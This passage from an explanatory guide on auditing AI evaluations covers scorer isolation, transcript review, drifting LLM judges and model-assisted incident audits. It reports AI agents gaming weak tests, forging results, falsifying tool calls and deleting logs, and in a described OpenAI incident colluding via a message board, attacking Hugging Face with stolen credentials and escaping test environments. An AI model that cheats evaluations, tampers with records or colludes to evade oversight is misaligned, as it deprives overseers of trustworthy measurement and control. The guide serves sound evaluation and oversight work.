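| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are limited evidence because the researchers told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the network controls, and it made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge.

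### Weak tests and other limits of the design

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 successful attacks. A converted task keeps its original tests, so SplitBench accepts whatever those tests accept. The native graders also accepted 40 of these 47 attacks. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. In another, an image-similarity test accepted a single-pixel image.

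SplitBench can't determine how a program produced its values. In one of the faked solutions, the agent was supposed to add new statistics to a software library, but its code called another library that already had them. The Oracle also can't distinguish a repair the agent worked out from one it found online.

Limiting which websites an agent can visit doesn't control what it does on them. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents passed notes between runs through a package server they had permission to use. Some tasks don't fit the design, such as those that require a running service or a minimum speed. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still relies on the test software's own report for regression tests, which check that existing features haven't broken.

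Better isolation can't fix a bad test, and finding bad tests takes skilled labour. Dan and colleagues used models to flag suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Pro, then had 23 engineers spend 404 hours reviewing them. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. They classified 56 of these 480 tasks as too easy to pass and 403 as liable to fail correct work, though many of the repairs were small.

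*Benchmarks as Software* reports a similar problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an audit found defects in 28 of 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points but the ranking of the agents barely changed. This is some evidence that comparisons between agents on the old version are sound, but not that the old scores correctly showed whether an agent cleared a fixed threshold.

### Separation compared with transcript review

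Reviewing transcripts can catch some of what separation misses, such as an agent looking up the answer. CAISI gives each transcript to three reviewer models, with a list of known tricks, the score and the intended solution. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and that the published figures count cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI designed early versions to flag too much, according to *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Staff then checked the flagged cases and refined the instructions.

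| | Separating the scorer | Reviewing transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| When the cost arises | Once per task | After every run |
| What it handles well | Altered tests and forged results | Looked-up answers and code written only to satisfy the tests |
| What it misses | Weak tests and forbidden sources | Actions that the transcript doesn't record, and tricks the reviewer doesn't recognise |

Converting the 180 tasks to SplitBench would have cost about $3,000 at list prices, and agents took about as long per task after the conversion as before. BenchShield's full audit, which combines model reviewers with records from the host machine, costs $5 to $10 per run. Auditing ten agents on 180 tasks would cost $9,000 to $18,000, and each new agent would add to that. Reviewing only the passing runs or using a simpler reviewer would cost less.

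The evidence on how well transcript review works is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that a model reading only the task, the transcript and the score judged 36% of runs correctly. BenchShield, which also had records of network use, the files that reached the scorer and the origin of the score, gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right on 121 of them (96%). The researchers had chosen tasks where inspecting the benchmark's files was not enough to reach a verdict, so transcript review is probably right more than 36% of the time in ordinary use.

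Luo and colleagues got much better results from model reviewers that also saw the submitted work and the scorer's output. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31. The model reviewers matched them on all 31, but this sample is small and leaves out the cases that people found hard. A reviewer also depends on a record that the agent partly writes, so the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer.

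The retailer needs both methods, but separation should come first because it stops forged results from counting and leaves the reviewers fewer kinds of cheating to find.

### An inspection in eight steps

The first six steps below examine the benchmark, and the last two examine a particular score. An auditor with only a few days to assess one published score should start with step 7.

1. Trace one verdict back to its evidence. List every file, program and report that the scorer uses, and mark those that the agent or its code can change.
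2. Submit an empty answer and the reference solution to every task. The empty answer should always fail and the reference solution should always pass, as they do on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Then submit work that crashes the tests, and confirm that a crash never counts as a pass.
3. Look for answers within the agent's reach, including in the project's history and on permitted websites. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, also suggest planting canaries, which are random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one turns up in an answer, the agent has been somewhere it shouldn't have.
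4. Grade saved work from earlier runs again in a clean environment, and investigate every verdict that changes.
5. Have a coding agent attack a private copy of the benchmark, with a fixed budget and written limits on what it may touch. After each repair, replay the old attack and let the agent search for a new one. Luo and colleagues found that a repair could block the recorded attack while leaving the same answers available by another route.
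6. Ask engineers to write plausible but wrong solutions for a sample of tasks. Any that pass reveal weak tests.
7. Review the transcripts of the passing runs behind the score. People should check the flagged runs and a random sample of the others.
8. If the review finds exploited passes, close the route, rerun every agent on all the tasks and report both sets of scores. Use the same network settings for every agent. CAISI learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online.

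## Judges that change or are withdrawn

An evaluator can change even when the agent it tests has no access to it. Suppose the retailer's support assistant passes 75% of its test conversations in March and 68% in June, although the supplier hasn't changed the assistant. The table lists seven changes to the evaluator that could explain the fall.

| What changed | How it moves the score | What reveals it |
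|---|---|---|
| The model behind a name | An undated name such as "gpt-4o-mini" starts to point to new weights | The model name the provider returns, or regrading stored answers |
| The judge's release | The retailer switches to a newer model | The evaluator's change log |
| The judge prompt | Someone edits the rubric or the instructions | A saved copy of every full prompt |
| The parser, which extracts the verdict from the judge's text | It misreads a new format | The judge's raw text |
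| Nothing except chance | The judge gives the same answer a different verdict on another run | A second run with the same settings |
| The provider's content filter | It blocks more or fewer conversations, so the average covers different ones | Refusal counts for each run |
| The service | The provider withdraws the model and the retailer has to replace it | The provider's retirement notices |

### What a new release changes

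*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, covers two upgrade paths. The first runs through four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), and the second through four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The judges graded 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers from LLMBar, 894 pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 from Chatbot Arena and 200 single answers to technical questions.

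Only one upgrade, from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, produced a statistically significant gain after correction for the 18 tests. It raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar and by less on Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the previous one by more than 2.2 points. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 judge (76.9%) did no better than the smallest (77.9%).

Replacing a judge with one of similar accuracy can still change many verdicts. If each is right on 85% of pairs, they could disagree on up to 30% of them, because they may be wrong on different pairs. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, therefore looked at how individual scores changed. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals, adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences. Each version also scored the proposals a second time, to show how much the scores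 varied without an upgrade.

| Upgrade | Shift in the average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Part of that beyond rerunning the same version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (possibly chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

These results contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They also show that a judge's average score is a poor guide to how its scoring has changed. Gemma's average hardly moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to its scores could not correct the change.

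Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so someone who spot-checked the explanations might have noticed nothing wrong. Mistral could still distinguish good from bad in code reviews, and its scores for the proposals spread out somewhat when the researchers reworded the prompt. Most of the 59% turnover would have happened without the upgrade, because the old version was already inconsistent.

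### Edited prompts, parsers and repeated runs

An edit to the judge prompt can change scores more than a new model does. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, Zhu had ChatGPT grade the same eight stored Gemini outputs with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score out of 10 was 0 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking the required structure with the first version, and none with the other two. The entire change came from the judge prompt, but eight outputs are too few to show how often this happens.

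Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how changing the judge model or its instructions affected the scores of about 1,500 assistant replies, using five criteria and a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted the average scores by −0.01 to +0.07. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but telling it to grade strictly shifted them by −0.15 to +0.03.

That instruction was meant to change the scores, but rewording instructions without changing their meaning can change verdicts too. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often the verdicts of 25 judges changed when the instructions were reworded, then subtracted how often they changed when the same instructions were repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. The researchers don't interpret the difference for judges whose verdicts match less than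 90% of the time under identical instructions, because that much noise can hide the effect of wording.

The effect can also differ between criteria in the same rubric. Choi, Park and colleagues added typos, line breaks and synonyms to judge prompts in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026). GPT-4o-mini's ratings of summaries met their standard for stability on relevance and coherence but fell far short of it on fluency and factual consistency.

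Parsers cause a similar problem, and an evaluator that keeps only the final verdicts can't detect it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points when pairs of judges debated before deciding. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first response, and it kept no raw responses, so the researchers can't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. If the retailer keeps the judge's raw text, it can correct a parsing error without calling the judge again.

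Even when nothing changes, a judge may not repeat its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that pair. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's word choice) to zero reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In a smaller test, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

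These figures are probably higher than the retailer would see. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, and the answers swapped positions between runs, so some of the changes may reflect position bias. A vote of 11 runs was enough to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time on average, but for the least stable pairs even 50 runs fell short of that level.

Random changes matter less for a pass rate than for individual verdicts, because they partly cancel out. Suppose each of 400 verdicts has a 10% chance of departing from the judge's usual one. Two runs would disagree on about 72 answers, but their pass rates would typically differ by about 2 percentage points. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when a single verdict matters or when two assistants have similar pass rates.

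### Perspective API

Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored the toxicity of texts from 0 to 1 since 2017. Research has depended on it longer than on any other outside scorer. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to remove toxic text from training data. A model trained on text filtered with Perspective may have an advantage when Perspective also grades it.

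Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time, and users could not stay on an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored texts from published studies to find out how much this mattered. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether models produce toxic continuations. Perspective had classed 21,744 of these openings as toxic by September 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023, a fall of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

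The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, scored each model's outputs once, when it added the model, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When HELM was about six months old, rescoring the outputs of all 37 models changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place.

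Published comparisons between methods had the same weakness. The paper on UDDIA, a technique for making models less toxic, took the scores for competing methods from an earlier study. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, UDDIA's toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the published results.

Updating a judge can improve its scores. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) reports that the first version of Perspective's toxicity model performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version treated such words more fairly. Freezing the first version would have kept scores comparable but preserved that bias. Researchers needed access to both versions for long enough to score the same texts with each.

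Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new scorer on those texts and compare its scores with Perspective's, but from 2027 they won't be able to get Perspective scores for a new model's outputs.

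Providers often withdraw the language models that evaluators use as judges. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in September 2025 that it would shut down several dated GPT-4 versions on March 26, 2026. Choosing a dated version therefore protects an evaluator from some changes to the model but not from its withdrawal.

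### Replacing a judge

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The retailer can similarly connect an old judge's scores to a new one's by having both judges grade a bridge set, which is a fixed collection of stored answers.

1. Store the assistant's answers, the full judge prompts, the judge's raw responses, the refusals and the final verdicts. Without the answers, the retailer can't grade the same work again.
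2. Fix the dated model name, the prompt, the parser and the sampling settings, and change only one of them at a time. Zhu advises treating even a prompt edit as a migration, with a small trial first and a way to reverse it.
3. Draw the bridge set at random from realistic conversations, and include answers from every assistant the retailer wants to compare.
4. Before the old judge disappears, have it grade the set twice and have the new judge grade it once.
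5. Compare the verdicts answer by answer, separately for each assistant and type of conversation.
6. If the new judge differs from the old one by more than the old judge's two runs differ from each other, start a new series of scores. Regrade stored answers from earlier versions of the assistant so that the new series has a history.

The test set has to resemble real work, because a small selected sample can underestimate the change. When Zhang and Yang tested the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions changed on 48 selected proposals, compared with 33% on the larger pool. The main problem was still visible in the small sample: the judge had become stricter, though it could still tell good proposals from bad.

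In the retailer's case, the bridge set consists of 400 stored answers from March. The old judge passes 300 of them and the new judge passes 272.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Old judge fails | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

The pass rate falls from 75% to 68%. Both judges graded the same answers, so the 7-point drop comes from the change of judge, not from any change in the assistant.

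To check that chance doesn't explain the drop, the retailer can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 52 verdicts that changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, about 26 would go each way, with a standard deviation of √52 / 2, or 3.6. The actual number that changed to fail is 40, which is 14 more than expected:

z = (40 − 12) / √(40 + 12) = 28 / 7.21 = 3.9

A result at least this far from zero would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 3.5 to 10.5 points. A test that treated the two sets of verdicts as separate samples would give a z of only 2.2, because it would ignore that both sets are verdicts on the same answers.

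The two judges could disagree on many verdicts and still produce a z near zero. If 40 verdicts had changed in each direction, a fifth of the verdicts would have been different but the pass rate would have stayed the same. The retailer should report both the number of changed verdicts and the change in the pass rate, and compare them with the results of the old judge's repeat run.

The test doesn't show which judge is right. Staff can find out for this set by grading only the 52 disputed answers, because the judges are either both right or both wrong on the other 348.

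The retailer's March and June answers both score 68% with the new judge, so there is no sign that the assistant got worse. With 400 answers from each month, however, the margin of error on the comparison is about ±6 points, so a small decline is still possible.

The retailer should not add 7 points to future scores, because the gap between the two judges may be different for another assistant. It also has to reconsider its 88% launch threshold, which it chose for the old judge. If the new judge is stricter, keeping the threshold at 88% unintentionally raises the standard.

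### Detecting unannounced changes

A bridge set can also reveal a change the provider hasn't announced. The retailer regrades some of the stored answers at regular intervals. Since those answers never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge or the software around it.

Li tested a continuous version of this check by simulating an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the judge regraded one of 200 human-labelled answers for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When the judge regraded one of 50 labelled answers for every 20 new items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of text. Even with the larger set, the method needed a median of about 500 new items to detect such a small shift.

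Testing for a change in the judge after every new verdict creates false alarms unless the test accounts for the repeated checks. Li found that a common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent results, raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs where the judge had not changed. His own method accumulates evidence in a way that keeps the overall risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often someone checks.

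The retailer could instead check once a month. Over a year, twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Requiring a z of about 2.9 instead of 1.96 reduces that chance to about 5%, and the worked example's 3.9 would still count as a change. At the prices quoted earlier, the judge's input for each check would cost at most $4.

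### A frozen judge or a stronger one

An open-weight judge removes the risk of withdrawal if the retailer keeps the weights, software and settings. A dated version of a hosted model offers less protection. Customers can't inspect the weights, and Zhang and Yang warn that fixing the version name does not guarantee the weights stay the same.

A hosted judge may make fewer mistakes, but the retailer should test this on its own labels. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that developers often prefer smaller models trained specifically for judging, which can outperform leading models that have only been given a prompt.

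A newer open-weight model can also replace a much larger judge. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the Apertus language model team replaced a 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which needed four server nodes, with a 27-billion-parameter one that fits on a single node. The smaller judge scored 84.0% on JudgeBench and the larger one 77.5%. Their averages on RewardBench 2 were almost equal, but the smaller judge was 6 points worse at detecting off-topic answers and 11 points better on questions with several correct answers. Similar averages therefore do not justify combining the two judges' scores into one series.

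Freezing a judge also preserves its faults, as the first version of Perspective shows. A frozen judge may become less useful as the assistants it grades improve, and suppliers have more time to learn what it rewards.

The retailer can use a frozen judge to follow changes over the years and a stronger hosted judge for launch decisions, if the hosted judge makes clearly fewer errors when checked against staff labels. If their error rates are similar, the frozen judge is the better choice for both purposes. Running both also gives the retailer early warning that the hosted judge may have changed. If its scores fall while the frozen judge's stay level, the retailer can check by having it regrade old answers.

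## Audits that use the audited model as a tool

An auditor can check a judge against a few hundred answers that staff have graded. But investigating an incident that involves hundreds of agents may mean reading billions of tokens, which only a model can do in the time available. The most convenient model may be one that took part in the incident.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a message board that one of them had set up and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer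 worked.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would take a person reading 300 tokens a minute about 72,000 hours, or 36 working years.

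The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not use. The analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated each passage they flagged from 1 to 5. Other analysis agents read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions. The investigators read many messages and some excerpts from transcripts, most of which the analysis agents had picked out.

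OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned relying on the company's model could weaken the investigation.

### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Spot checks were difficult because excerpts made little sense without their context. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues expect there are other errors they haven't caught.

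GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, in a message that called the change "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the project's owner might have too.

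The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent deliberately played down the deception. But the second opinion was even more lenient than the first, so asking the same model again did not correct the error. A fixed correction for leniency wouldn't work either, because the investigators suspect that the agents also exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

The investigators also had no protection against deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined in forbidden activity during the incident, and reading about agents helping one another could have made it more likely to help those agents too. The investigators noticed no lies but aren't confident they would have. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the researchers don't believe the model deceived them but can't confirm that it didn't.

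The investigators reply that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They also believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. The first point justifies using a model, but it doesn't make the results more reliable. More investigators or more weeks could not have replaced the model, but they would have let people check far more of its work.

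### A record that the target can alter

A false record can mislead even an honest and accurate reader. At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded commands or outputs did not match what had happened. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

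The true number is probably higher. An earlier search for deception missed all the falsified tool calls, and a later search designed to find them still missed several, including some by the agent that had set up the message board. Wijk and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to the complexity of the falsifications, and possibly to gaps in the transcripts. More skilful falsifications would be harder to find, so finding only crude ones is weak evidence that there were no others.

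Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent took a forbidden action. A reviewer notices such actions 90% of the time when the record is complete, and never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if half of the agents that take the action also remove it from the record, a clean review reduces the chance only to about 6%. Even a reviewer who never missed anything in the record could reduce it only to about 5%.

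Keeping logs where the target can't reach them protects against only some kinds of tampering. Several agents edited or deleted logs in their own workspaces, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. The falsified tool calls still got into the transcripts because OpenAI recorded whatever output the agents' environment returned. An auditor therefore also needs records from the outside services the target interacted with. For example, Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13, which matches the transcripts. To check a refund, an auditor would use the payment provider's record of the money it sent.

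OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, after agents had obtained administrator rights on the computers that hosted it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

### Which findings depend on the analysis agents

The investigation's findings don't all depend equally on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Other evidence | Strength |
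|---|---|---|---|
| Agents posted over 70,000 messages and files | A program sorted the entries by fixed rules | Investigators inspected samples | Strong |
| The order of events is broadly right | A program estimated the time of each action | OpenAI supplied 20 true times, which matched to within a few minutes | Strong, except where a transcript has few recorded times |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | Analysis agents searched all transcripts | Investigators know of cases the search missed | Good as a minimum, poor as an estimate |
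| Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it | Analysis agents labelled each agent's motives | None; the investigators had no time to inspect the labels closely | Moderate |
| Agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans | Analysis agents searched all transcripts | OpenAI's own monitoring had found nothing notable so far | Weak |

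The last finding is weak because a sympathetic, careless or deceptive reader could have produced it. Another negative result is more convincing. The analysis agents found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. If GPT-5.6 Sol were too sympathetic to the agents, it would probably have found too many such cases, so sympathy is an unlikely explanation for the result. Carelessness could still explain it.

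### Limits on access and publication

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

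OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of them. This time an analysis agent traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the transcripts. The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on this third visit. An auditor who can't choose the sample should therefore ask for a second source, such as the message board, to check it against.

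OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of their test environments as early as May.

The company could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could state whether the company had removed anything important. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

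Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and refuse the investigators access next time. Others pointed out that using a model involved in the incident to analyse it would fail in the most dangerous case, where the models really were working together against people. They asked why the investigators had not used Claude or an open-weight model.

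The investigators' statement about redactions partly answers the second objection, but it does not address the questions OpenAI excluded from the start. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and giving them the data that exposed the gaps in its first selection. The objection to the choice of model is strongest for findings that something did not happen, because a second model could have searched for what the first missed.

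### Models that debug their own evaluations

A model can also affect an audit before anyone reads a transcript. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could use such work to influence how its own abilities are measured.

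Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training was unlikely to produce a model with coherent, dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the results behind it may come from software that the model helped debug, though outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute makes it somewhat less circular. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

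The model can distort a score even if it has no harmful goals. Suppose the retailer's support assistant gives good answers in 430 of 500 test conversations, but faults in the scoring code fail 10 of the good answers and pass 10 bad ones. The errors cancel out, and the score is correct at 86%. An engineer then asks a model to find out why some good answers are failing. The model fixes the errors that fail good answers but not the ones that pass bad answers, so the score rises to 88%, the retailer's launch threshold. Each edit is correct, so a reviewer who approved them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

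### Judges from the family under review

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 raises a related problem, because much of the evaluation relied on closely related models. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. Two other Anthropic models questioned Opus 4.8 in the automated behaviour tests: Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training.

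Anthropic acknowledged that scores from Opus 4.7 might reflect that model's biases. But it treated the problem as minor, partly because a separate test had checked whether the judge scored work more favourably when told that Claude had produced it. An outside critic replied, correctly, that such a test can detect favouritism towards a name but not mistakes that the judge shares with the model it scores. Research on self-preference also suggests that names explain little of why models favour their own work.

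Anthropic says that human experts also inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts and that the whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert time. But the tests generated tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so people can have read only a small share. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran their own tests on a smaller scale.

Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the assessment and found it mostly accurate. It also recommended stating that none of the evaluations tested whether the model was gaming its training. That criticism is more useful than the approval because people can check for themselves whether a test is missing, whereas a related model could approve the work because it overlooked the same problems as the evaluators.

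### Checks for an audit that needs a model

Suppose the support assistant has been paying refunds to customers who weren't entitled to them. The retailer wants to know how often this happened and why. It plans to have its current judge, which comes from the same developer as the assistant, read all 20,000 conversations from the past month.

A program can list most of the improper refunds from the payment provider's records, which the assistant can't alter, so the judge only has to help explain what went wrong.

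No program can find some kinds of misconduct, such as misleading a customer about the policy. The retailer can estimate how much of this the judge misses by planting cases with known answers. Staff could add misconduct to copies of 50 real conversations and mix them in with the rest. Suppose the judge flags 40 of the 50, and staff confirm misconduct in 100 of the real conversations it flags. If it detects real misconduct at the same 80% rate, there were about 125 real cases. The uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of roughly 113 to 149. The estimate will be too low if the real cases are harder to detect than the planted ones, or if the judge recognises the planted ones as a test.

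Planted cases can also reveal a bias toward the assistant. The judge evaluates each case twice, once with the assistant's reasoning and once with only its actions and their results. If its verdicts are consistently more lenient when the reasoning is included, staff should read the serious cases themselves.

The retailer should run a second model, from another developer, on the same conversations without giving it the first judge's conclusions. Staff can then examine the cases where the two models' conclusions differ. If the conversations are too confidential to send to another company, the retailer can run an open-weight model on its own machines.

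Because both models may miss the same cases, staff should also read a random sample of the conversations that neither flagged. If they read 300, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each, and find no misconduct, the true rate could still be slightly over 1%, or about 250 conversations. Random reading is much less effective for long transcripts, because a 10,000-token excerpt from a million-token transcript has only about a 1% chance of containing a particular action. Such excerpts can reveal common problems but will usually miss a single serious one.

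If a model wrote or repaired any of the evaluation code, a person who understands the code should review every change. The reviewer can start with changes to the scoring rules, the test data and the list of excluded cases, since these affect the result most directly. Running the old and new code on the same stored answers shows which verdicts changed and in which direction. If nearly all of them changed from fail to pass, the reviewer should look just as hard for bad answers that still pass. In the earlier example, that search could have found the other 10 errors and brought the score back to 86%.

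## Deciding what a score can be used for, and reporting it

After an audit, the retailer may know that its judge is lenient towards the new assistant, that 40 verdicts are missing and that the supplier has seen the judge's scores. It still has to decide whether to use the score. A score too unreliable for a launch decision may be good enough for a nightly software test.

### From findings to a decision

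The auditor works out how far the true result could be from the reported score, allowing for the errors the audit measured and those it couldn't rule out. If every value in that range leads to the same decision, the retailer can accept the score. For example, a score of 97% clears a threshold of 88% even if it is 5 points too high. If some values would change the decision, the retailer has four other options:

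- Correct the score, if staff have measured the judge's errors on this target's own answers.
- Restrict the score to comparisons in which the judge makes the same errors on both sides.
- Replace the evaluator, if the judge barely separates good answers from bad or produces too many false alarms for staff to handle.
- Withdraw the result, if people may already be relying on it and the stored outputs aren't enough to repair it.

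How strong the evidence has to be depends on what a mistake would cost.

| Use of the score | Cost of a wrong score | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly test of software changes | An engineer's time | How much the score varies when nothing has changed |
| Monitoring live conversations | Staff time, or a missed failure | The share of flags that are right, and some check for missed failures |
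| Choosing between assistants | A worse product | The judge's error rates for each assistant |
| Launch | Harm to customers | A confidence interval that includes the judge's errors and lies entirely above the threshold |
| Public ranking | Misled buyers and unfairly ranked companies | Error rates for every target, and results under other reasonable scoring rules |

The retailer should set these requirements before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to choose ones that its preferred assistant meets. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also starts from an organisation's own objectives and sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around them.

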